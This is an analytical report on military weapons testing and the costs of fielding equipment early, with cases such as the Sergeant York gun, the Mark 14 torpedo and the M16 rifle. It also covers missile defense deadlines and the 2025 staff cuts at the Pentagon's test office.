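The Army wanted the Sergeant York quickly and thought it had found a safe way to save time. It would build the gun largely from parts already proven elsewhere, let the contractor design it to meet general requirements, and keep its "hands off" during development. The Army expected this to take less time than an ordinary program and costs to grow less.

But proven parts do not necessarily work well together, and the Army had little evidence that these did. Testers ran a short combined developmental and operational trial in late 1981. The Army approved production in May 1982. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, it released the complete operational results only afterward. He also criticized the Army for analyzing the developmental results selectively and making overly optimistic assumptions about performance.

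The contractor delivered a prototype for reliability tests the same month. The Army found it unacceptable and abandoned the tests. Pentagon officials said that some parts were close to wearing out after two and a half years of constant testing, and that the prototype lacked features planned for the production model. GAO had warned in 1983 that there would be little dependable information on the gun's reliability until two years after production began. It recommended a formal assessment before the Army ordered the next batch. The Pentagon refused, saying that the Army assessed the gun continuously. A limited trial in 1984 exposed shortcomings in the gun's performance.

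The Pentagon defended the early production of the Sergeant York gun as urgent and said that delay would have cost more. It later cancelled the gun, so the early start gained the Army very little. This outcome may not be typical of weapons produced before testing, since the other four weapons that GAO studied stayed in service for many years.

### Early production without early use

Five years later the practice was still common. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1990) refers to 41 earlier cases in which the Pentagon had approved production before operational testing was complete, or in some cases had even begun. GAO examined three reasons officials often gave: they had no prototypes to test, concurrency left no time, or they had to start production to have something to test. It found that none of these ruled out earlier testing. Of six then-current systems, five had prototypes built or under construction,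 but only the Navy had used its prototypes for operational tests before production or planned to do so.

GAO suggested that the services had another motive for getting weapons into production quickly, which was to make them harder to cancel. It described this attitude as "build now and fix problems later". The tactic may have been sensible for a service that wanted to keep its weapon. DOT&E reported to Congress on 52 systems between 2006 and 2011 and found 16 of them unsuitable, yet none of the 52 was cancelled.

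Producing equipment sooner does not always get it to troops sooner, and it can end up in storage instead. The Navy and Air Force began producing five radar warning receivers, which tell a pilot that an enemy radar is watching, before testing was complete. Some went into storage, while others went to combat units even though testers had judged them unsuitable. More recently, the Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs. They are also going into storage, and the Army may use some for testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO blames such waste mainly on poor planning and does not say that missing tests caused it.

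The F-35 is a far larger case of concurrency, with close to a thousand aircraft delivered before the Pentagon approved full-rate production. GAO reports that the Pentagon finished the original development program in March 2024, more than a decade late and $250 billion over the planned cost. That sum covers much more than refitting early aircraft, so it does not measure the cost of concurrency.

### A faster route with immature technology

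The middle tier of acquisition lets programs skip many steps required of major programs, so it provides a rough test of whether those steps slow weapons down. The Pentagon intends programs on this route to finish within five years. In July 2026 GAO found growing evidence that they were not delivering usable weapons any faster.

Two figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) often appear together, but they describe different programs:

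- **18 of 40** is the number of middle-tier programs that began with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. Engineers rate technologies on a nine-point scale of readiness, and GAO counts anything below 7 as immature, except in satellites, where 6 is enough.
- **Over 12 years** is the average time that major defense acquisition programs are expected to take from their start to a first usable capability. Some of these programs began on the middle tier, but the figure is not an average for that route.

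GAO examined 75 major defense acquisition programs. The 43 that had delivered a first capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not yet delivered one and expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over 12 years. The remaining 15 had classified dates or none. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is misleading, because 12 years is the total time to deliver a first capability, not the length of the delay. The figure seems to describe only the 17 programs that had not yet delivered, since the average for all 60 programs with dates would be about 11.4 years.

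Some middle-tier programs have been fast. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. But the program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines expects to deliver its first capability 14 years after starting its middle-tier effort. The projects are very different, and middle-tier programs still do some testing, so this comparison can't show how much delay trials cause. It suggests, though, that removing steps is not enough to make a program fast if its technology doesn't work yet. GAO recommended that the Pentagon admit only mature technologies to such programs or develop immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

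Late programs can also run short of time for testing. Two major programs had officially postponed their first capability by about a year or more since GAO's previous assessment. Eight others had postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests or production decisions, and several programs kept their promised delivery dates despite the delays. Keeping those dates leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find. A trial in such a program may appear to cause the delay when engineers had already used up the time set aside for testing.

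### Where testing itself loses time

Even so, testing causes some delays that are unrelated to faults in the weapon. Air Force testers told GAO that they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiations to get data and models from a manufacturer. They depend on acquisition officials to secure access through the contract, and those officials often bring testers in too late. Testers themselves have also delayed repairs. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that, historically, testers usually shared their findings only after the final report was signed, so engineers had to wait to start fixing problems that the testers already knew about.

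Navy testers complained instead that some program managers put off talking to them while trying to solve technical problems. The acquisition system gave managers little reason to come sooner. GAO looked at eight programs in detail, and officials in nearly half had not consulted testers when they drew up their plans for developing and buying the weapon. These accounts do not show how much time the Pentagon loses overall, but a year of negotiation over data hurts troops waiting for a sound weapon, who, as GAO notes, have to rely on older and less capable equipment until it arrives.

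GAO's remedy is to test early and repeatedly, which it lists among its leading practices. It also wants testers to combine developmental and operational tests where possible, and to use digital twins, which are computer models continually updated with data from the physical equipment. Army testers already use digital models of their vehicle ranges to run many more trials than they could hold outdoors, and to simulate weather other than that day's.

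GAO gave some of the same advice in 1990, when it urged the Pentagon to test prototypes operationally before production and to use the results to guide repairs instead of as a pass or fail. The Navy had done this with an underwater surveillance system when it had a prototype of only one of the two main parts, and still found the results useful. The Sergeant York shows the limits of the method, because a worn-out prototype without the final features cannot reveal how the finished weapon will perform. DOT&E also pointed out that some problems become clear only when ordinary users operate equipment in realistic conditions, so early tests can shorten the final trial but cannot always replace it.

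The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report, accepted five in part and rejected one. Hegseth's November 2025 reforms also call for a more adaptable approach to testing. But involving testers in every program from the start would take more of their time, and Hegseth had already ordered deep cuts to the test office's staff.

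## Whether faults found in use are reported and fixed

A commander who fields equipment before its trials are over relies on its users to do some of the testing. For a fault to be fixed, a user has to notice that something went wrong, attribute it to the equipment rather than to bad luck or a mistake, and report it. The people who can change the design then have to believe the report, engineers have to find a remedy, and someone has to get it to everyone who has the equipment. The process can stall at any step, so *m* in the earlier model, which counts the months users take to find a fault, should instead count the months until the remedy reaches them.

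### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest American submarine torpedo when the war with Japan began in December 1941. It could explode on contact with a ship or beneath it, where the hull had no armor. To explode beneath a ship, it used a magnetic trigger that sensed how the steel hull altered the earth's magnetic field. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for designing the torpedo, testing it at Newport, Rhode Island, and correcting its faults. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own history of the war, describes three main faults.

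| Fault | First signs in the war | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about 10 feet too deep | First months | Bureau told crews of the error, August 1942 | Up to 8 months |
| Exploded too early | August 1942 | Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic trigger, July 1943 | 11 months |
| Hit the target without exploding | First months | Lighter firing pin and stronger spring, September 1943 | Up to 21 months |

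Newport had tested the torpedo many times, but under unrealistic conditions. Engineers had put the depth control where it misread the water pressure. The instrument that recorded depth on test runs was also badly placed and made the same error, so their readings matched. Practice torpedoes carried a light, buoyant head so that crews could recover them, while the real warheads kept getting heavier. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody checked how far under they went.

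The bureau tested the magnetic trigger with a live warhead on 8 May 1926, sank an old submarine with the first shot, and never repeated the test before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. Even one success in one shot is weak evidence, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level it is consistent with a weapon that works only one time in 20.

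There were warnings in peacetime. In 1938, destroyer crews off California found that half of their torpedoes had failed and that many had come up with mud on their heads from water 90 feet deep. The officer the bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling. A year later, Newport reported that magnetic triggers were going off early for unknown reasons. A visiting physicist found four causes and told the bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

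By June 1942 the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. The Navy had relieved some captains of command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Some of these judgments were fair, but nobody could assess a captain properly while his torpedoes were passing beneath their targets.

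Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, tested how deep the torpedoes ran by having his crews fire them into a fishing net from 850 yards on 20 June 1942. He did not have the bureau's specific approval, which the Naval Submarine League describes as a risk to his career. A torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut a hole at 25, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The bureau rejected the results because it thought the test torpedoes were badly balanced. Lockwood changed their heads to meet the objection and got the same results. On 1 August the bureau told the fleet about the error, though it did not yet know the cause. Captains could then compensate by setting their torpedoes to run shallower.

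That exposed the next fault, early explosions. Many torpedoes had been running too deep to set off the magnetic trigger. Now that they ran closer to the surface, they entered a ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull and could explode as much as 50 feet short. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 percent of their shots, while the bureau estimated from combat reports that it was no more than 2 percent. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. According to NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, many captains left port with the trigger on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land. This protected their crews but probably made the trigger look more reliable than it was, since a torpedo with the trigger off could not explode early.

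On 24 July 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic trigger switched off. (NavWeaps dates the order to June.) Submarines in the Southwest Pacific kept using it until the spring of 1944 under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, an experienced torpedo designer. According to the bureau's history, Christie was not satisfied with the trigger either, but feared that the Navy would abandon the idea if his command gave it up too.

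### Why the duds took longest

Crews had complained of duds almost from the start of the war, but these complaints were confused with those about other faults. On the day of Nimitz's order, the submarine Tinosa found a large Japanese tanker and crippled it with its first two salvos. The crew fired 15 torpedoes and claimed 12 hits, but none of the torpedoes fired after those two salvos exploded. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where an examination found it in good condition, which made it hard to blame the duds on poor maintenance.

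The bureau and Lockwood, who by then was at Pearl Harbor, tested the contact trigger separately. The bureau fired torpedoes at armor plates in Chesapeake Bay, while Lockwood's men fired them into a cliff and dropped warheads without explosive onto steel. Both found that a square hit caused too much friction for the firing pin to move properly, so the best-aimed shots were especially likely to fail. Newport had strengthened the spring behind the pin in the late 1930s, but faster torpedoes had since canceled out the improvement. Lockwood's men made the pin lighter, and the bureau adopted their pin and added a stronger spring. By NavWeaps' dating, the correction came about two months after the Tinosa's attack.

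Submarine captains joked that the bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". The bureau had some reason to doubt the captains. In mid-1943 the fleet's submarine command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. According to the bureau's history, this figure was wrong, but the fleet had supplied it. Some captains also reported hit rates above 60 percent and others below 10 percent with the same torpedoes in the same waters, which suggested that the crews made the difference.

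The history attributes the bureau's reluctance to misplaced confidence rather than a wish to hide past errors. The bureau may be judging its own motives generously, but either motive would have caused the same delay. A later article from the Naval Submarine League also defends the bureau in part, noting that each fault hid the next and that the bureau acted promptly once it knew what was wrong with the contact trigger.

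The delay also made later fixes harder to introduce. The bureau had improved magnetic triggers ready by the fall of 1943, but the fleet distrusted them, and nobody tried them in service after April 1944.

The bureau handled the electric Mark 18 torpedo more cautiously. The first ones reached the fleet in May 1943, and until that fall captains could choose whether to carry them. The torpedo also had problems, including a battery that gave off explosive hydrogen. By spring 1944 the bureau had answered most of the complaints, and in the last six months of the war the Mark 18 made up at least 65 percent of the torpedoes submarines fired. The bureau may have had more reason to listen to captains because they could refuse the torpedo.

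### What the Army had tested on the M16

A soldier knows immediately when his rifle jams, but he may not be able to tell whether the cause is the rifle, the ammunition or the way he cleaned it, all of which contributed to jams in Vietnam.

The Army's Infantry Board and Arctic Test Board tried an early version of the M16 in 1958 and 1959, and both recommended considering it as a replacement for the heavier M14. No test board had blocked the new rifle, but the Army kept the M14 and for several years bought the M16 only in limited numbers. When American units entered combat in Vietnam in 1965 and asked for it, there was no longer time for thorough trials, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968).

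The panel counted about 250 tests of the M16 rifle. Only two took place in the tropics, the only region where the Army had used it in combat. The U.S. Army's *Small Arms Test Policies and Procedures* (1968) records that testers tried the rifle in the Arctic and in climate chambers but never sent it to the Army's tropic or desert test center. The Army had written its testing rules for weapons it designed itself, and they gave little guidance on a rifle bought from a private company. Until August 1967, Army headquarters had no policy on testing improvements to equipment already in service, and most M16 tests were of that kind.

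The largest trials, in 1965 and 1966, covered mud, dust and extreme temperatures, but testers had only two M16s for these conditions. One already tended not to eject spent cartridge cases. The testers used it in four of the nine trials anyway, counted its failures against the model and never found out what was wrong with it.

### The powder and the chamber

The original ammunition used a powder made by DuPont. When the Army began buying in quantity, DuPont said it could not meet the specification for pressure and velocity. In the spring of 1964 engineers tested alternatives, and in June the Army approved a "ball" powder made by Olin Mathieson. The engineers had not measured how fast the rifle fired with it. The design limit was 850 rounds a minute, but in later trials rifles approached 960. At that speed the bolt mechanism could bounce when it closed, and the next round might fail to fire.

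Colt, the manufacturer, recognized the effect by September 1965 and in January 1966 proposed a heavier buffer to absorb the recoil. The Army adopted it in July, and production began in December, two and a half years after the change of powder. The Army did not complete a thorough test of the buffer until January 1968. Early that year, 16 percent of the men surveyed in Vietnam said their rifles still did not have one.

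The panel's figures suggest a more complicated explanation than the one in Time's *Defense Powder Pains*, which called the powder the root of the trouble. After the change of powder, rifles failed more often to fire and to eject. Failures to extract, in which the spent case sticks in the chamber, became much rarer, presumably because the new powder drove the mechanism harder. The panel warned that its data came from tests with very different conditions and were not "hard". Still, the powder does not seem to have been the main cause of failures to extract, which were the jams that soldiers found hardest to clear and that the press wrote about most.

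A Pentagon survey in 1967 attributed the M16's malfunctions mainly to dirty or corroded cartridges and poorly maintained chambers. When the Marine Corps inspected its M16s, it found about 65 percent unserviceable because of pitted chambers and replaced them at once. The lasting remedy was to plate the chamber with chrome, which resists corrosion. A technical team recommended this in late 1966, and the Army introduced it in September 1967.

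### Soldiers, cleaning kits and Congress

The team had gone to Vietnam in October 1966 at the request of the Army command there. It confirmed that rifles were malfunctioning and mainly blamed poor cleaning, wrong lubrication and worn parts. It also found frequent shortages of manuals, cleaning equipment and spare parts. Soldiers were neglecting their rifles partly because the Army had not supplied what they needed to maintain them. A book review on HistoryNet says that senior commanders falsely blamed the troops, and that the first cleaning instructions arrived only in mid-1967. The Army's panel lists instructions published in October, November and December 1966, but riflemen may not have received them.

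Other reports went no further than the people who received them. A second team visited in January and February 1967, and the panel could find no report or memorandum from its visit. The rifle's project manager often ordered tests and received the results without his superiors' knowledge. In the fall of 1966, Army headquarters asked the command in Vietnam whether soldiers other than infantrymen and some scouts needed M16 training before they arrived, and warned that the training would take rifles and ammunition from deliveries to Vietnam. The command said there was no need.

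Reports from combat were also selective. Marines in Vietnam reported fewer malfunctions of every kind than testers had found, except for failures to extract. The panel thought a man in combat was more likely to report a jam that was hard to clear. Anyone relying on those reports alone would have judged the worst fault fairly well but greatly underestimated the others.

In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee appointed a subcommittee under Richard Ichord to investigate, and it visited Vietnam in June. The subcommittee published no separate report on the trip, but notes by two colonels who were there record that at least half of the men interviewed had had serious malfunctions, mostly failures to extract. About half preferred the M14. Many men lacked a cleaning rod and a chamber brush, the two most important cleaning items, though there was no general shortage of cleaning equipment.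 In its October report, the subcommittee judged that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition bordered on criminal negligence.

Congress made it hard to keep blaming the jams on dirty rifles, and the chief of staff ordered the Army's own review within three weeks of the subcommittee's report. It is less clear that Congress brought about the technical fixes, since the new buffer was in production before the inquiry began and the technical team had already recommended chrome plating.

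Soldiers' care of the M16 improved more slowly than its parts. Early in 1968 the panel questioned more than 2,000 men in Vietnam. About 28 percent had received no training on the rifle since arriving, and 23 percent were oiling their ammunition, against all published instructions. The panel judged the latest M16s satisfactory if soldiers maintained them properly, though still less reliable than the M14. By then, the Army's equipment command had begun sending a representative with major new items to the first units that received them, to report any faults.

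### The Ajax armored vehicle

Ajax is a tracked reconnaissance vehicle that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. Soldiers suffered from its noise and vibration during trials, which the Ministry of Defence halted while it investigated. Users had reported the problem, but their warnings had not reached the people in charge in time, and official reviews published in 2021 and 2023 examined why. Unlike the faults in the Mark 14 and the M16, this one appeared before the vehicle entered service, so the trials had given the ministry a chance to correct it without exposing whole regiments.

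In November 2025 the government declared the first Ajax units ready for operations. Later that month about 30 soldiers fell ill after using the vehicles on an exercise, and the Army suspended training with them. The second set of injuries could mean that somebody had accepted a remedy that did not cure the original fault, or that the vehicles had a new fault that the trials had missed. The suspension at least shows that the Army now acted quickly on reports of injury, although 30 soldiers falling ill on one exercise is much harder to overlook than scattered complaints from trial crews.

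### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's small attack drones are the strongest case for learning in use. The pilot steers by live video and usually sees when the picture breaks up or the drone loses its link. A basic model costs a few hundred dollars, so a unit can afford to lose several while trying a new antenna or radio frequency. Pilots often send complaints and video straight to the manufacturer by messaging app, and some units make changes in their own workshops. Manufacturers often say they have changed a design within weeks. When Russian jamming became too strong for radio control, for example, both sides turned to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable.

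Units also have some power over manufacturers. Since 2025 they have been able to earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on drones through Brave1, a government-backed market. A manufacturer that denies a fault therefore risks losing customers.

Much of what outsiders know about this system comes from manufacturers, units and officials who want to show how well it works. Models also change quickly partly because the enemy can make a good design obsolete in a few months, so a newer model is not necessarily more reliable. With so many manufacturers, a correction that one brigade obtains may never reach another. A drone's failure can also endanger infantry who were depending on it to stop an attack.

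### What made feedback fast

Visible failures did the most to get a fault fixed when little else could explain them. Torpedo crews had complained of duds for well over a year before the submarine Tinosa repeatedly hit a crippled tanker with torpedoes that didn't explode. The fault was then fixed in about two months. The M16's failures were just as visible, but dirty rifles also jam, so the Army could blame soldiers for not cleaning theirs, which was partly true.

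Cheap weapons are easier to experiment with. The Navy's destroyer torpedo of the same period cost $10,000, and nobody learned how deep it ran, partly because the Navy wanted to save torpedoes. Rifles are cheap too, but the M16 still took years to correct because the Army had to change parts, ammunition and habits throughout the force. Ukrainian units can try a new drone without waiting for every other unit to adopt it.

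An engineer in direct contact with users can ask what happened before they forget or change the story. Submariners at Pearl Harbor could examine the Tinosa's torpedo and test a remedy at the same base. A soldier with a jammed M16 had no such contact with the engineers in charge of its powder, who had not measured the effect that mattered to him.

People who receive a complaint may also resist it if accepting it means admitting a mistake. The Bureau of Ordnance was judging its own torpedo, and Army commanders who blamed dirty rifles had failed to ensure that every soldier had a cleaning rod. A Ukrainian manufacturer also has a reason to deny faults, but its customers can go elsewhere, whereas American submariners had to use the torpedoes the bureau gave them.

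Use alone seldom identified the cause of a fault. Months of combat had convinced submariners that their torpedoes were faulty, but it took test shots at a net to prove that the torpedoes ran too deep, and shots at a cliff to help show why they failed to explode. A commander who fields equipment early therefore still needs someone who can run such tests quickly without needing the designer's permission, which Lockwood was supposed to have.

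## Why warnings are overruled, and what protects the people who give them

Admiral Lockwood could test the Navy's torpedoes without the designers' approval because he commanded the submarines that fired them. Most testers don't have that power. They give their findings to officials who may have strong reasons to field the technology and who sometimes control the testers' budgets and jobs.

In December 2000 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reported that the department often let programs move to their next phase when test results "clearly indicate the systems are not ready". POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, written in 2002, quotes the finding and describes several of the programs that led to it. An official may have reasons to overrule the testers even while believing them.

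### Budgets and signed contracts

Congress provides money for weapons year by year, and a program that isn't ready to spend its share may lose it to another. In 1988 the Air Force wanted to begin low-rate production of 40 C-17 transport aircraft. The defense secretary cut the number to 10 because operational testing had not begun. The cut was prudent, and later tests gave early warning of problems, but the cut also showed managers that they could lose 30 aircraft by being behind on testing. A manager could respond by testing sooner or by arguing that the tests mattered less than people thought.

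Once a contract is in place, following a warning becomes more expensive. The Army's contract for the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun gave it three options to order production batches. It used two of them in 1982 and 1983 to order 146 guns, although a demonstration had already shown that the radar was unreliable and the hydraulics leaked. The Army did not tell the contractor that its performance was "totally unacceptable" until February 1984. The Pentagon had spent more than a billion dollars on the gun by the time it cancelled the program.

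Lockheed had built 40 C-5 transports and made wing parts for 20 more before anyone noticed that the wings were defective. The Air Force had to repair 77 aircraft, and replaced their wings completely in the 1980s. Closing a production line and paying off suppliers are real costs of waiting, and a better reason to continue than money already spent. Officials who sign a contract before the tests therefore make it more reasonable for their successors to ignore the results.

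### Managers who leave before the results

The officers who run weapons programs usually move to another post before anyone knows how the weapon turned out. In 2008 GAO reported that managers of major programs begun since 2001 had stayed about 17 months on average, less than half as long as Pentagon policy required. The final test report on the Navy's torpedo software came almost three years after fielding, and the V-22 took nearly five years to recover from its crashes. A manager can cite on-time delivery in his next performance review and leave the faults to his successor.

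These figures show that managers have an opportunity to leave problems behind, but they don't show that many do so deliberately. A new manager may also find it easier to stop a failing program because someone else started it, but will have less time to learn what the testers have been warning about.

### Missile defense and the 2004 deadline

The American ground-based missile defense system is a good example of technology fielded to meet a political deadline. Its interceptors are rockets in silos in Alaska and California. Each rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which is supposed to destroy an incoming warhead in space by steering itself into it.

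In February 1998 a panel under Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, reviewed the Pentagon's flight tests for missile defense. It found that managers had responded to the urgency of the work with tight schedules and too few tests. The panel called this a "rush to failure" and warned that haste would cause delays, because engineers would have to investigate and repeat each failed flight. That August North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, which strengthened the case for hurrying.

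Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld lifted many of the ordinary rules on 2 January 2002. According to POGO, his memorandum exempted the new Missile Defense Agency from the requirement that military commanders specify what a weapon must achieve before the Pentagon tests and buys it. The agency would instead field whatever capability it had. Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, gave the example of an ordinary requirement that might forbid deployment until a system had a 95 percent chance of killing ten missiles within five minutes. Under the new approach, the department might accept a 90 percent chance against eight missiles in six minutes.

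Thomas Christie, the director of the Pentagon test office, observed that this left no firm requirements against which to judge whether the system was effective or suitable. He also had to negotiate for developmental test data that the law entitled him to. In March 2002 he told senators that he expected to be able to do his job eventually. But parts of the system were still too immature for his office even to plan their operational tests.

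General Ronald Kadish, who ran the agency, argued for going ahead in an interview that month. He said the country had "zero probability of intercepting a ballistic missile" and that someone would have to judge whether anything above zero was useful. Commanders in Afghanistan similarly judged the Predator drone by comparing it with having no drone.

On 11 December 2002 a test failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Six days later President George W. Bush announced that the first interceptors would be in place in 2004. Bush had reason to worry about North Korea, and he faced an election in November 2004. It is hard to tell how much each influenced the date, but neither had anything to do with when the interceptors would be ready.

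The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors never left the ground. An interceptor of the type in the silos first hit a target in September 2006. The agency then began installing a new model of kill vehicle before it had hit a target in a test. The new model failed twice in 2010 and first succeeded in June 2014. Interceptors also hit their targets in 2017, 2019 and December 2023. From the first attempt in 1999 to the end of 2023, interceptors succeeded in somewhat more than half of about 20 tests.

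Welch's panel was right that haste would lead to failures and repeated work. Bush still met his deadline, and even an unreliable interceptor may be worth having. Suppose each one has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, and crews fire four at one warhead. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 percent. But interceptors of the same design can fail for the same reason. If there is a 20 percent chance that they all share a disabling flaw, firing even a hundred cannot raise the chance of a hit above 80 percent. Tests are the main way to find such a flaw before an attack.

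President Trump set a similar deadline in May 2025, when he said that Golden Dome, a much larger missile defense system, should be operational before his term ends in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that a system built as Trump's original order described would cost $1.2 trillion. The office's analysts got their first briefing from the program's office only on 25 September 2026, after Senate committee staff had intervened, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators have proposed $9.4 billion for the system in fiscal 2027. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that its space-based interceptors would not do well in real tests. Whoever runs those tests will be under pressure to prove his prediction wrong before the deadline.

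### Fear of a rival

An enemy's progress can be a good reason to overrule testers, because it endangers the people the weapon is supposed to protect, while a manager's budget or promotion is not. But officials often keep evidence of that progress secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the threat justifies the hurry.

The B-1B bomber shows how rushing a weapon into service can leave it unable to meet the threat it was built for. The United States built it to get past Soviet air defenses, and the Air Force hurried to deploy it by 1986. More than half of the fleet had arrived before testers began work on its defensive electronics. They then found that the systems for detecting and jamming enemy radar interfered with each other. Nancy Kingsbury of GAO told Congress in 1991 that earlier tests might have revealed, while there was still money to try something else, that the design could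 not be repaired. The bomber may have deterred the Soviet Union anyway, if Soviet planners did not know how badly its defenses worked.

### The reviewer's opposite incentive

Reviewers have reasons to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals had been too frequent to count. Patients injured by a drug can testify before a committee, but those who die for lack of one usually never learn that it existed.

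Patients can change this if they know what they are missing. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which it later used to approve aducanumab.

Weapons testers also get blamed for delay. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* reports that when the armed services committees set out to reform acquisition while Michael Gilmore directed the test office, they planned to look at everyone who could slow programs down, starting with his office. A director risks personal blame for missing a fault, but the whole office may suffer if Congress or the secretary comes to see it as an obstacle.

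It is hard to tell from the office's record whether it asks for too much testing, because nobody seems to have kept a list of the extra trials that found nothing. POGO cites two extra trials as successes. After the Air Force had approved full-rate production of the C-17, the office insisted on a trial of mass parachute drops, which nobody had tested. Turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation made some parachutes partly deflate or collapse. The office also demanded another trial of the Javelin anti-tank missile because engineers had made more than 50 changes since its operational test, and the trial exposed a fault that stopped missiles from launching.

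### What happens to overruled advice

The person entitled to decide may be right to reject a warning. What happens to the warning afterward determines whether anyone can check that decision later, or protect themselves from the fault in the meantime.

| Treatment | Who learns of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the order | Everyone who receives the order | Maxwell's note that the Pershing was not cleared |
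| Reported to Congress | Legislators, and the public if the report is open | The test office's annual reports |
| Classified | People with the right clearance | The full 2019 report on the Navy's torpedo |
| Left unwritten | Only those who heard it | The second technical team's visit to inspect the M16 in Vietnam |

Recording the warning in the order makes it hard for the decision-maker to claim later that nobody objected. The warning also reaches the people who will use the equipment, if someone passes the order down. But written records can also obscure a problem. During the V-22's operational test, the Navy waived more than 20 major deficiencies, so they did not count against the aircraft. For example, it was not cleared to fly in icing conditions and carried no defensive weapons. The Navy then recommended full production. POGO found no evidence that the waived deficiencies caused either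 of the crashes in 2000, but the waivers made the test verdict more favorable than the aircraft deserved. Christie later told the services to stop granting such waivers on their own. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the director's annual report should now include any waivers and departures from test plans.

A report to Congress reaches people who can withhold funding. The U.S. Code requires the director to send the annual report to the secretary and to Congress at the same time, by 31 January, so the secretary cannot hold it back while officials argue about its conclusions. When Christie told senators in 2002 that he was negotiating for missile defense data, Representative John Tierney asked GAO to investigate. But legislators do not have to act on what they read, and they may want a weapon built in their districts.

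Classification keeps a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, which is a good reason to restrict the details of how a torpedo can be defeated. It also keeps them from outside engineers, journalists and most of the public. Officials use a milder label, "controlled unclassified information", for material that is not secret but that they still want to restrict. In 2022 Congress amended the test office's statute so that if the director sends Congress an annual report under either kind of restriction, the director must also send a version that anyone may read, according to the U.S. Code.

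Written warnings are harder to ignore than unwritten ones and easier to prove afterward, but they can be almost as useless if nobody passes them on. By the time the Pentagon approved full production of the Bradley armored troop carrier in 1979, limited tests had shown that its armor could not protect the soldiers inside. GAO found in 1986 that this information had not reached the main decision-makers. According to Military Times, Army officials allegedly misled Congress about the Bradley's performance, and Congress responded in 1986 by putting the test office in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive.

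Advisers can also resign, as three members of the FDA's committee did over aducanumab. Resigning draws attention to their objection, but they lose their vote on later drugs.

### The cuts at the test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon test office to cut most of its civilian posts and to end its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. That August the Pentagon acknowledged to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review.

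The order reduced the authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so fewer people left than the figures suggest. The office sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025. It also regained some posts, and had 45 by that September according to Military Times. GAO gives this breakdown:

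| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because GAO left out units that the reorganization abolished. By January 2026 the cyber staff was almost back to its former size, but the group that covers the Army's and Marines' ground equipment had about a quarter of its posts.

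The whole department lost staff, but the test office lost a far larger share. The department lost nearly 93,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026). It had employed more than 700,000.

The office also lost its contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that stores the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff could not use the data for about two months. They also had less space secure enough for classified work, and GAO found gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. The order abolished the posts of the senior civilian deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the armed services. More junior staff took over those duties in addition to their own. A general may find it easier to put off an analyst several ranks below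 him than a deputy of his own standing.

### Fewer programs under oversight

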